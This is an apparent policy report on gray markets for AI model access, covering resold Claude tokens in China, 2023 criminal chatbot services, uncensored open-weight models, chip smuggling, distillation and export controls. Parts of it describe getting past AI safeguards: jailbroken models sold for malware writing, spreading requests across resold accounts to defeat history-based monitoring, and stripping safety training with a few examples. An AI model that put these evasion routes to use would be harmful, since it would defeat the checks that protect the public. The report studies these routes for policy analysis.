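Wu and colleagues also screened 3,332 responses to ordinary programming requests for signs of tampering and confirmed no malicious additions. Four services returned instructions to run software tools after the researchers had forbidden this, but none did so on the second visit. The test would miss attacks that begin only during a long session with an AI agent, and other researchers have found malicious edits by services that route agents' requests.

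Wu and colleagues tested only services with English-language websites that accepted card or PayPal payments and small deposits, and they sent every request from the United States. Their results are a reason to be wary of cheap access in general, but they don't measure the Chinese market, where customers pay through other channels and buy from different sellers.

### Are the logs for sale?

A resale service can read every request and answer that passes through it. Records of programmers working with Claude would be valuable to a company training its own model, since they contain real problems, Claude's steps towards a solution and signs of whether the answer worked. Several Chinese developers told Qian's audience in public discussions that the cheap access is only a way to attract customers and that the profit comes from selling these records.

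Qian states that the systematic harvesting and sale of proxy servers' logs remain unverified, and the evidence is circumstantial. Collections of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning have appeared on Hugging Face without a clear source. This shows that such data circulates, but not that it came from a reseller. Lenhard quotes an anonymous forum user who calls distillation a multi-billion-yuan industry without giving proof. Yet *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, a news summary of Qian's research, states as fact that proxy servers sell the logs, and only later warns that some of the claims lack independent confirmation.

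The low price isn't good evidence of log sales either. Qian argues that resellers need income from selling logs to charge only 5 or 10 percent of the official price. But a reseller using stolen cards has almost no costs, and one that answers requests with a small open-weight model has very low costs. Either could profit at these prices without selling logs.

Buyers can't check what happens to their data. Wu and colleagues point out that a service can store every conversation and still return perfect answers. A company with confidential code should therefore assume that a reseller might keep it, even if most don't.

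### Legal status in China and the United States

In China, it is illegal to provide an AI service without registering it and passing a security assessment. Most resale services do neither. Qian reports that small ones usually go unpunished, that the risk of punishment grows with size, and that the Chinese government currently has little interest in stopping Chinese developers from using American models.

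Zhang and colleagues, who carried out the CISPA audit, note that American developers' terms prohibit any resale of the keys that give access to a model, and that OpenAI warns it may suspend accounts that resell access from unsupported countries. It is less clear whether resale is also a crime. Dagher, Xiao and Feldman (2026) call it illegal in their Lawfare article *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence*, and argue that the US government has the tools to go after the resellers.

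Whether reselling access is a crime probably depends on how the reseller got its accounts. Paying with a stolen card is fraud anywhere. A reseller that pays Anthropic for a subscription and shares it with ten people in Shanghai has clearly broken a contract, but it is harder to say which criminal law it has broken. Customers usually can't tell which kind of seller they are dealing with. Export law may not help much in prosecuting resellers. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog about the Fable 5 order argues that neither the export statute nor its regulations establish that access to a model counts as an export. The Commerce Department had earlier advised that using software remotely isn't an export, which supports that argument.

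### What resale escapes and what it doesn't

Someone who buys real Claude access from a reseller avoids Anthropic's regional limits and identity checks, but not its refusal training or filters. Qian writes that American developers "do not control inference" for these users, which goes too far, since Anthropic still runs the model. Developers do lose the ability to tell who is asking, and the reseller decides whether the request reaches the real model.

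Safeguards that depend on a user's history are weaker when the developer can't tell who is asking. If one person asks ten innocent-looking questions that add up to something dangerous, a developer that sees them all from one account has a chance of noticing. A reseller may spread those questions over ten accounts, each of which also carries hundreds of other people's requests. Anthropic's Clio system looks for patterns across accounts and has caught networks that produced spam with very similar requests. Qian thinks it would do much worse against a careful attacker whose requests have little in common. Closing an account also has little effect on a reseller's customers, who never owned it.

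Qian also argues that a terrorist could hide in the same way as a Chinese programmer. That is plausible, but filters would still apply to each request, so the terrorist would find resold Claude harder to misuse than an uncensored model run at home. Resold access does more damage to rules that depend on knowing the customer, such as regional bans and systems that give vetted specialists a less restricted model.

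Anthropic can still trace some large users. Fortune (2026) reports that when Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation in February 2026, it counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for many of the accounts to look like ordinary heavy users. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* explains that the company linked Moonshot to its campaign because data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and that it noticed MiniMax's campaign of more than 13 million exchanges while the campaign was still running. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in late June Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest such attack yet.

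Qian objects that Anthropic and the White House treat these account networks as built by a few laboratories for distillation, when much of the demand comes from people who just want to use Claude. Both views can be true, and Anthropic's figures cover only the campaigns it could attribute. But if Qian is right, the resale market would keep most of its customers even if Anthropic stopped every laboratory.

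### Criminal services in 2023

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of AI services built for crime. It dates from the early days of ChatGPT and is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers searched 13,353 listings on nine underground marketplaces and forums for mentions of language models and found 14 services for sale. They also found 198 free chatbots with the same purposes on two public platforms where anyone can set up a chatbot. Of the 212 services in total, about 93 percent could write malicious code, 42 percent could write phishing emails and 17 percent could build scam websites.

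Many of the free chatbots among the 212 were probably made by people playing with jailbreaks, not by criminal businesses. Lin and colleagues counted a free chatbot if it gave at least one usable answer in three attempts at a malicious request. The paid market had only 11 sellers. One of the best-known took in $28,325 over about two months in the summer of 2023, based on payments to its cryptocurrency addresses.

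Prices ranged from $5 to $199, mostly for monthly subscriptions. Lin and colleagues compared them with the $399 price of a conventional computer worm, which makes the AI services look cheaper than they were. Buyers of the worm got a finished product, while chatbot subscribers still had to ask for the code, test it and repair it. Three months of this at $199 a month would cost $597.

Buyers also risked paying for nothing. Lin and colleagues obtained nine working samples, two of them free. Three other sellers took their payment and never provided access, and forum users complained of similar losses. Some of the working services wrote code that ran and got past antivirus scanners. Others did poorly, especially at building fake websites.

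Few sellers, if any, had trained a strong model of their own. Most of the services whose workings the researchers could identify either gave access to OpenAI's models through a jailbreak or a plain web page, or used a free uncensored model. Ordinary business decisions by the companies they depended on could therefore shut them down. By March 2024 only four of the nine sampled services still worked. Three had stopped because OpenAI retired the old models behind them, and two because their websites had shut down. Nearly all the original advertisements were still up, so counting them would have overstated the number of working services.

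### Counting uncensored models

Criminals who don't want to depend on OpenAI can run an uncensored model instead. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 such models on Hugging Face, 25 of which had more than a million downloads each.

Hugging Face had over 700,000 language models by mid-2024, too many to test one by one. The researchers collected 17,104 models using existing lists and search terms such as "uncensored" and the names of well-known model families. They mapped how the models were related from the descriptions their makers had posted. For example, if someone had retrained a model on a collection of harmful text, the map linked the new model to both the original model and the text. The researchers labelled 2,436 models as censored or uncensored from their descriptions and trained a program to judge the rest from the links in the map.

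This is a sensible way to search a huge site, because models derived from an uncensored model usually lack safeguards too. The program also did well on models the researchers had labelled. As a more direct check, they sent 55 harmful requests to each of 84 randomly chosen models from the uncensored group and 22 from the censored group. The uncensored models answered 69 percent of the requests without a refusal, and the censored ones answered 23 percent.

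The download figures are much less informative because the researchers defined an uncensored model broadly, as any model without proper filtering or ethical safeguards. This includes ordinary base models released before any refusal training. The most downloaded "uncensored" model, with almost 20 million downloads, is Mistral 7B, a general-purpose base model from the French company Mistral that developers have used to build many harmless products.

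A few such models account for much of the download total. The average of 15,461 downloads across 11,598 models implies a total of about 179 million. Mistral 7B and two later versions that follow instructions had 42.5 million, or nearly a quarter, and the ten most downloaded models, most of them general-purpose, had almost half. Only about 8 percent of the models had more than 10,000 downloads. The study is good evidence that uncensored models are plentiful and easy to find, but download counts don't measure how many people want a model for its lack of safeguards.

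The same study has better evidence of use. Lin and colleagues found 52 websites and 229 publicly available programs that ran on uncensored models. Much of what they offered was erotic role-play and uncensored chat, including some sexual content involving children, but some services offered help with hacking or malicious code. One site reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. If all of them paid, it would earn about $280,000 a month, far more than the best-known criminal seller of 2023 did. On underground forums, experienced members were teaching newcomers to build their own replacements for the paid criminal services, leaving sellers little to charge for except convenience.

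Hosting sites have limited control over the spread of these models. About a third of the 11,598 had already spread to at least one of five other major platforms, so many would remain available even if Hugging Face deleted them all. The number of new uncensored models also grew, from 42 in April 2023 to 872 in March 2025.

### The British warning of November 2026

By late 2026, attackers were using general-purpose models with free hacking software. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in November that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that attackers were connecting network-security testing programs to cheap, capable open models or to illegal resellers of model access. Some of the attacks broke into organisations' systems or put their services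 out of action.

UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports rise in AI-driven attacks* describes simple attacks, in which attackers looked for systems exposed to the internet and tried lists of weak passwords. The NCSC saw no new kinds of vulnerability, but the tools could find in minutes a weakness that might have gone unnoticed for years. The capability lag gives little protection against attacks like these, because a model half a year behind the frontier can also try weak passwords. Better passwords and fewer exposed systems would protect an organisation whichever model the attacker had.

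The NCSC's mention of resellers is also the best evidence so far that criminals use resold access as well as open-weight models. Anonymity and low prices are the most likely attractions. However, the warning doesn't break down use by source, and the rise coincided with the release of free automated hacking tools, so the warning doesn't establish that any safeguard or rule pushed attackers from one kind of model to another.

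State hackers also use open-weight models. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that, according to the NCSC, Russian groups adapt and retrain open models for intelligence work instead of developing their own. A state with skilled staff has little need for a criminal service, and by using an open model it can avoid leaving records with an American developer.

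### Competition with lawful open-weight models

The two markets compete with lawful open-weight models in different ways.

| | Resold closed model | Service built for crime | Lawful open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Frontier, if the reseller supplies the real model | That of whichever model is behind it, in 2023 usually one available elsewhere | About four to ten months behind the frontier for the best models |
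| Price | Often 5 to 15 percent of the official price, plus any inflated usage | $5 to $199 in 2023, mostly per month | $0.04 to $0.95 per task in July 2026 for two leading models |
| Trust | Customers can't check the model or what happens to their data | Some sellers took the money and delivered nothing | Customers can choose among known hosts or run their own copy |
| Legal risk | Breach of contract, unlicensed in China, and fraud if the accounts are stolen | Criminal for the seller, and for buyers who use it to commit crimes | Usually none for lawful use |

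Resale is a stronger competitor than expected from the theory. If a reseller sold Fable 5 at a tenth of its July price, a task would cost about $0.28, less than a third of the $0.95 it would cost with Moonshot's Kimi K3, a weaker model. DeepSeek, at $0.04 per task, would still be cheaper for routine work.

The risk of getting a fake model narrows the reseller's advantage. In the earlier example, the task is worth $100 if the frontier model does it and $80 if the open-weight model does. A customer who pays a reseller $0.28 for the real frontier model comes out $99.72 ahead, compared with $79.05 for the open-weight model. If the reseller's substitute produces a result worth only $60, the customer still does better on average with the reseller unless the chance of a substitution is above about 52 percent. A student or hobbyist might take that gamble, particularly if they can spot a bad answer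 and switch sellers, but a bank couldn't, because the calculation leaves out losses from a leaked document or an unnoticed wrong answer.

Criminal services have a much weaker position. Their main advantage is that they save beginners the trouble of setting up a model. That advantage has probably shrunk since 2023, because lawful open-weight models have become far more capable and forum members give away instructions.

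Closing resale services would therefore have mixed effects. Many Chinese customers would probably move to GLM, Kimi or DeepSeek, which are legal, familiar and easy to pay for in yuan. That would serve a rule meant to keep American models out of China, and might slow distillation. It would also move those customers from a model that Anthropic can still filter to models whose safeguards anyone can remove. Most of them write software and would cause no harm with either kind of model, but the few who want help with an attack would face fewer restrictions than they did with resold Claude.

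## Enforcement cases: chips, cloud computing, accounts and resellers

Closing a resale service is one of several ways to act against suppliers of alternatives to regulated models. American agencies have also targeted the chips that train and run models and the data centres that rent out those chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI have closed accounts in bulk. Seizures and mass closures are evidence of enforcement, but they help regulated models compete only if the alternatives then cost more, fall further behind or come from fewer suppliers.

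### Chip smuggling

Since 2022 the United States has required a licence to ship Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training language models, to China. Two years later, data centres in China charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight restricted A100 chips, compared with about $10 in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips* cites a Financial Times estimate that at least $1 billion of banned chips reached China in three months. By mid-2025, a server with eight B200 chips sold there for $420,000 to $490,000, about 50 percent above the American price. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that year that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion.

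The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, from December 2025, describes Operation Gatekeeper, in which a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips under false shipping papers, with more than $50 million in funding from China. Prosecutors charged two other men and alleged that members of the scheme bought chips by pretending to have American customers. Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN", and the shipping papers declared the chips as generic computer parts.

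The authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash. The network moved about $20 million of chips a month. Breaking up a network of that size would have removed about 6 percent of the trade in mid-2025, which was worth more than $330 million a month based on a Financial Times estimate.

The government also eased its export policy in January 2026, when the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, replaced presumed refusal with case-by-case review for chips such as the H200. The Insider's *WP*, a Russian summary of a Washington Post investigation, reports that the department approved the sale of nearly 580,000 Nvidia chips to Chinese companies early in the year. But in April the US and Chinese governments were still arguing over the conditions for the H200, and none had shipped.

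The price of smuggled chips rose steeply in 2026. The April figures below come from *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters story in The Standard, and the June figure comes from Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*. In November, Washington Post reporters asked for prices in Shenzhen's electronics market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. Each server contains eight chips.

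| Date | Chip | Price in China | Price in the US | Chinese price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | B200 | $420,000–490,000 | About $300,000 | 1.5 |
| Late 2025 | B300 | About $590,000 | $500,000 | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | B300 | $1 million | $550,000 | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | B300 | $1.1 million | $400,000–550,000 | 2 to 3 |
| September 2026 | B300 | $2 million | $500,000–600,000 | 3 to 4 |
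| November 2026 | B300 | $3–3.4 million | $500,000–600,000 | 5 to 7 |

Enforcement probably caused much of this increase. The traders who spoke to Reuters linked the shortage to a crackdown on smuggling and to the March prosecution of a co-founder of Supermicro, which builds servers with Nvidia's chips. Dagens PS's *Förbjudna Nvidia-chip säljs dyrt på svarta marknaden* reports that Taiwan and Malaysia had also tightened their checks on shipments. Worldwide demand was growing too, but that can't explain why the price rose about 75 percent in China and 10 percent in the United States between late 2025 and April 2026. Some of the difference reflects faster growth in Chinese demand, but these figures can't separate that effect from the effect of the shortage.

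The November figures are also asking prices, and nobody has checked what buyers paid. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* warns that many of the advertisers may be middlemen or scammers. One trader predicted that supplies would run out within two or three months, but traders also have a reason to say this to hurry customers.

High prices keep chip smuggling profitable even when many shipments are seized. If punishment and the cost of evasion are left out, the formula for illegal goods implies that a smuggler who sells at 1.5 times cost breaks even when the authorities seize a third of the shipments. A smuggler who sells a $550,000 server for $3 million can lose more than four fifths of them and still break even. Money alone will therefore keep attracting people to the trade, and prison is a stronger deterrent than seizure. Hsu faced up to 10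 years, and one of the two men charged faced up to 20. Prison mainly deters people within reach of American courts. Chinese law doesn't forbid selling the chips, so dealers in Shenzhen can operate openly. One told reporters that customers from Russia and Iran had been buying from the shop for four or five years.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of B300s. A cluster of 4,000 would cost about $275 million at American prices and $1.5 billion at November's Shenzhen price. The second figure is about 20 times what DeepSeek earned in the first seven months of 2026. Few laboratories could pay that, and using chips in another country was cheaper.

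### The accusations against Moonshot

On 22 July 2026 the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Chiacu, Sanders and Rozen, *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*). Kratsios also said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to make Kimi K3. Exame's *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções* (2026) notes that Kratsios published no evidence.

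The Chinese embassy called the accusations "entirely unfounded". Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper, National Business Daily, that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, which denies distillation but doesn't address where the chips came from. The Straits Times reports that Moonshot had an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips, a large part of its total capacity. Nobody has said publicly how many restricted chips the government thinks Moonshot used.

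The accusation about Fable is the weaker of the two. *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that some experts doubted Fable could be the main source of K3's abilities because the two launched so close together. Fable was on sale for three days in June and then from 1 July, and Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July. Moonshot could have done some late training on Fable's answers in that time, but most of K3's development must have come earlier. Moonshot could still have used older Claude models, and Anthropic had already accused it of collecting 3.4 million exchanges with them.

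The accusation about chips depends on whether Moonshot bought the servers or rented them. Commerce Department guidance had made clear that a Chinese-owned company needed a licence to buy them, even through a foreign subsidiary. Renting time on servers in Thailand did not require one, because the export rules covered shipping chips but not using them remotely. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he was considering sanctions and a trade blacklist for Moonshot. The government closed the rental route four months later.

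### Renting chips abroad

Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers and that American officials suspect of diverting chips to China. Megaspeed bought about $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Insider.

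In early November, before the government acted, Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires chip sellers to get a licence before sending chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of a chip's speed. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters story. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more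 advanced chips.

Several provisions deal with obvious ways around the limit. It applies wherever the data centre is, and it covers a customer's subsidiary in any country if the parent company is in China. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the department adds up the computing power of digitally linked sites, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that if a data centre won't identify its customers, the law presumes that the chip seller knew about the forbidden use. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, though companies based in the United States are exempt.

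A limit of 750 H100s restricts training a model far more than running one. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second and might achieve 40 percent of that during training. At that rate, 750 of them would take a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations, roughly what Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for V4 Pro. A company could rent smaller numbers of chips from several unconnected data centres, but they would be little use for training, because the chips that train a model have to exchange results constantly. They would work well for running a finished model, because each site can handle requests on its own.

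Existing operators have until mid-February 2027 to get licences, so the early effects come from companies that acted before then. The Business Times cites reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries and that Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Tom's Hardware says the region now has more computing capacity than it can sell. Meanwhile, demand has moved to hardware. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that thousands of B300s went up for sale after the rule, and that one dealer credited the rule for a surge in sales. Smugglers seem to have gained some of the customers the data centres lost, which helps explain the prices in Shenzhen.

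### Delays in Chinese laboratories

Z.AI planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. Tom's Hardware blames a shortage of chips, but one of the two people who spoke to Reuters said that American developers' defences against distillation had held the model up, and that the new rental rule could delay the launch until early 2027 or later. The rule took effect in the same month as the planned release, so it can't have caused much of the delay so far. In late November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which is built on an existing base model of 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large.

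Moonshot is more exposed because it trains on rented chips and prefers foreign providers. It has released a major model about every six months, but one person told Reuters that Moonshot expects the gap between releases to reach 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Kimi K4 could then be delayed until mid-2027. Moonshot has been trying to rent computing in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors.

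A longer interval between releases increases the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier on release as before. Suppose a developer's models are four months behind the frontier on release. With a release every six months, its newest model is between four and ten months behind, or seven on average. With a release every 12 months, the average is ten. Users would experience the full three-month increase only if every other open-weight developer also slowed down, and interim versions such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would offset part of it.

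All these forecasts come from anonymous insiders, and laboratories that want looser rules or an excuse for a late model have a reason to exaggerate the effect. Still, Moonshot's scrapped deal is consistent with a real shortage, and the November rule is the most likely of the measures here to lengthen the lag. The effect can be tested in 2027, when the models that laboratories are now trying to train should appear.

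### Huawei's chips as a replacement

Among Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek has been trying longest to do without Nvidia. In 2025 it tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers working in its offices, but never completed a successful run, according to eWeek's *DeepSeek's AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*. It trained on Nvidia chips instead and used Huawei's to run the finished model. It has since been moving its software from CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, to Huawei's equivalent. The shortage of Nvidia chips has pushed other Chinese companies toward Huawei too. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* reported in April 2026 that some of the country's biggest technology firms were scrambling for Huawei chips.

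Huawei's chips are still far behind Nvidia's, but the gap is smaller for running models than for training them. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, against 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. The gap in memory speed, which often limits how quickly a chip can produce answers, is only about fivefold. Epoch AI estimated in November that it would take about 14 data centres like Huawei's in Horinger to match SpaceX's Colossus 2. That estimate excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, which the new rule targets.

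Export controls therefore delay Chinese laboratories, but their drawbacks may grow over time. Every laboratory that moves its software to Huawei's system becomes less dependent on chips that Washington can withhold, and gives Huawei a customer to learn from. Huang has long made this argument, which also serves Nvidia's interest in selling more chips. The evidence so far supports it for running models. For training, the only detailed case is DeepSeek's failure in 2025, which predates the current generation of Huawei chips.

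### Closing accounts

Distillation is cheaper than buying chips, and developers of closed models have tried to stop it by closing accounts. Anthropic reported roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts in February 2026, and a single network had managed more than 20,000 of them at one time. According to Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026), the White House warned in a memo on 23 April of "industrial-scale" campaigns that used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". That month the State Department instructed its diplomats to raise the matter worldwide, and claimed in the instructions that distilled models appear comparable to the originals on some benchmarks but lack their full performance.

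These steps didn't reduce the volume. In September Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation, about 12 times February's figure, and attributed them to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Anthropic may simply have become better at spotting distillation, and the two counts may cover different lengths of time, but neither possibility is evidence that closing accounts deterred anyone.

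New accounts are cheap to get. Qian compares the trade in identities to an earlier black market in iris scans for Worldcoin, a project that used them to verify people. Scans from Cambodia and Kenya sold for less than $30. If a reseller pays $30 for an identity to open a $200 subscription, and gets $2,000 worth of tokens from it before Anthropic closes the account a month later, the identity raises the reseller's cost from 10 cents to 11.5 cents per dollar of tokens. Customers would notice a difference in price only if identity checks became much harder to fool or accounts lasted only days. DT Next reports that some resellers, instead of posing as individuals, set up shell companies in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and the United States, which sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon.

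Developers have had more success by changing what every customer receives. A distiller learns most from a model's reasoning, and American developers now hide more of it. A false identity doesn't help a distiller get around this defence, but honest customers can no longer check how the model reached its answer. Anthropic described further defences in October. The two people who told Reuters about the delays at Z.AI and Moonshot said that safeguards against distillation were partly responsible. The title of an article Uren published in July said that America wouldn't beat the "distillation ecosystem". America hasn't beaten it, but seems to have slowed it down.

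Distillers can also move to a developer with looser rules. One of Reuters' sources said Moonshot has begun to distil models from Google and Meta because it has become harder to get data from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic refuses any company with majority Chinese ownership. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* reports that OpenAI and Google sold AI services to the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, which was legal even though the Pentagon lists all three parents as having likely ties to China's military. Google relies on usage terms that forbid distillation. OpenAI allows some Chinese-owned customers where it thinks it can enforce its terms, and in June it suspended users linked to Alibaba. A strict developer therefore protects its own model, but a Chinese laboratory loses access to frontier models' answers only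 if all the leading developers are equally strict.

### Legal action against resellers

The resale services have mostly escaped legal action, although Feldman and two co-authors think the US government has the tools to act against them. A separate article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, proposes putting companies that distil American models on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign companies. If the companies didn't stop, the next step would be a sanctions order under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block property and payments.

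These powers would work better against Alibaba or Moonshot than against a reseller with a few staff in Beijing. Alibaba buys foreign goods, has foreign investors and can't quickly change its name, but a listing would have little effect on a reseller that can reopen under another name within hours. The Entity List also may not cover remote use of a model, because it is doubtful whether that counts as an export.

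Prosecutors could reach the parts of the trade that touch the United States. Operation Gatekeeper succeeded because the chips had to pass through American warehouses and the people handling them were in Texas, Virginia and New York. Resellers don't need warehouses, but a shell company registered in the United States has a bank account and someone who signed a contract, and prosecutors can charge suppliers who pay with stolen cards. Closing these routes might raise the cost of bulk access, but the customers and shopfronts in China would remain.

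Acting against the shopfronts would require help from Beijing, which has little reason to give it. Resold Claude helps Chinese programmers work faster and may help Chinese laboratories train their models, while harming American companies. The Chinese authorities could close the unregistered resellers at any time, for example to protect domestic models from cheap competition. They already urge companies to choose Chinese chips over some Nvidia ones. Cooperation with Washington looks less likely since the November rule, which China's Foreign Ministry said violated understandings between the two countries.

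So far, then, enforcement has not made resold access dearer or noticeably scarcer.

### Why control weakens after training

Chip controls have had more effect than account closures or legal threats because training a model requires scarce physical hardware, and each stage after training requires less of it.

| Step | Computing needed | Who can be stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model | Thousands of linked chips | Chip sellers, smugglers, data centres |
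| Running a very large open-weight model | About one eight-chip server | Hosts and server owners |
| Removing its safeguards | Very little | Almost nobody |
| Copying its weights | None | The developer, before release |

Kimi K3 shows how steep the drop is. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1.4 terabytes, so copying them takes only a hard drive. A single B300 server, with 2.3 terabytes of fast memory, can hold the whole model and serve many users. Even at Shenzhen prices, the hardware costs $3 million instead of $1.5 billion, and in April a Chinese company could rent such a server for about $28,000 a month.

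Removing safeguards is also cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with ten training examples, for under $0.20, through OpenAI's own service for customising models. The UK's AI Security Institute has found that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to defeat current protections against tampering.

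Export controls also don't apply to most of the people who use Chinese models. A company in Ohio or a fraudster in London can run Kimi K3 on chips that Nvidia sold legally, at the same price as before. China's chip shortage could affect them later, by delaying the next model or leaving fewer developers able to train one, but they can keep using the weights they already have. The number of suppliers hasn't visibly fallen, as Moonshot, Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba are all still releasing models.

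The computing power used to run models may become more important. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that a model can make up for less training by working longer on each question or trying it many times, and gives the example of an ability that needs 10^26 operations of training in one design and only 10^24 in another. A laboratory short of training chips could take this route. Its customers would then need more chips for every answer, which would give the companies that host the model more influence over how people use it.

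### Checks built into the chips

Export control officers lose track of a chip once it leaves a warehouse. Nvidia refuses to service smuggled servers, but dealers have found ways to maintain them. Researchers have proposed building checks into the hardware to verify a chip's identity, location or use after the sale.

The basic method is attestation. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a report that outsiders can verify but can't forge without the key. To check a chip's location, a server in a known place could send it a message and time the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply within 5 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A chip sold to a data centre in Singapore and moved to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, couldn't reply in less than 26 milliseconds.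 Because a slow reply may only mean a bad connection, the owner would have to show regularly that the chip can reply quickly.

This would have caught chips like those in Operation Gatekeeper, whatever label they carried. Other proposals go further, such as FlexHEG, which Gomes describes as a set of hardware mechanisms that could log training runs and limit the computing power available to work that hasn't passed a check. Enforcement of the November rental rule could then rely on these logs, rather than the data centre's word, to establish whether a customer was training a large model.

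The most immediate obstacle is that chips without these features are already in use around the world and will go on working for years. Verifying millions of chips would also require an organisation that many countries trust, and Gomes favours a multilateral one with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Few governments would want their hospitals and ministries to depend on chips that a foreign power could inspect or restrict, and buyers with that worry could turn to Huawei. Another objection concerns civil liberties, because a chip that reports on its workload may also reveal what its owner is doing with it.

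The checks work best against large training runs. Gomes suggests that logs could help detect people removing safeguards, but the $0.20 experiment is evidence against this. A limit low enough to catch a job that small would also catch students, small businesses and nearly everyone else who adapts a model.

Checks on models in use face a similar problem. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict them and found that 15 already have working commercial components at major providers. They are reasonably ready for a cooperative company that wants to control ordinary customers, but Ansari rated none of them adequate against a well-resourced state that runs the model itself. The ratings apply only to commercial providers, not to someone running an uncensored model on a gaming card at home.

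## Policy arguments about rules that open-weight models can escape

Chip controls can slow the training of new open-weight models, but governments can do almost nothing to limit the use of a model once its weights are public. Some people therefore think strict rules on access are self-defeating. Others want to restrict foreign models too, or to write rules that do some good even though many suppliers will ignore them.

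### Whether restriction backfires

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting models backfires when it leaves people no supervised alternative. Users who lose a model they want turn to informal channels or to providers outside Western rules, and regulators then see less of what those users do.

The argument is strongest for countries that can't train their own models. Research that Gomes cites found that only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. A ministry elsewhere can run a small open-weight model on an ordinary server. Without that option, it has to send its citizens' data to a foreign company. It would still depend on that company even though the cost of answers as good as GPT-3.5's fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

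Gomes wants governments to act on open-weight models. Besides the checks built into chips, one remedy is subsidised access to monitored cloud services, which would keep more people where auditors can see them. Gomes accepts that anyone determined to avoid oversight would still leave these services.

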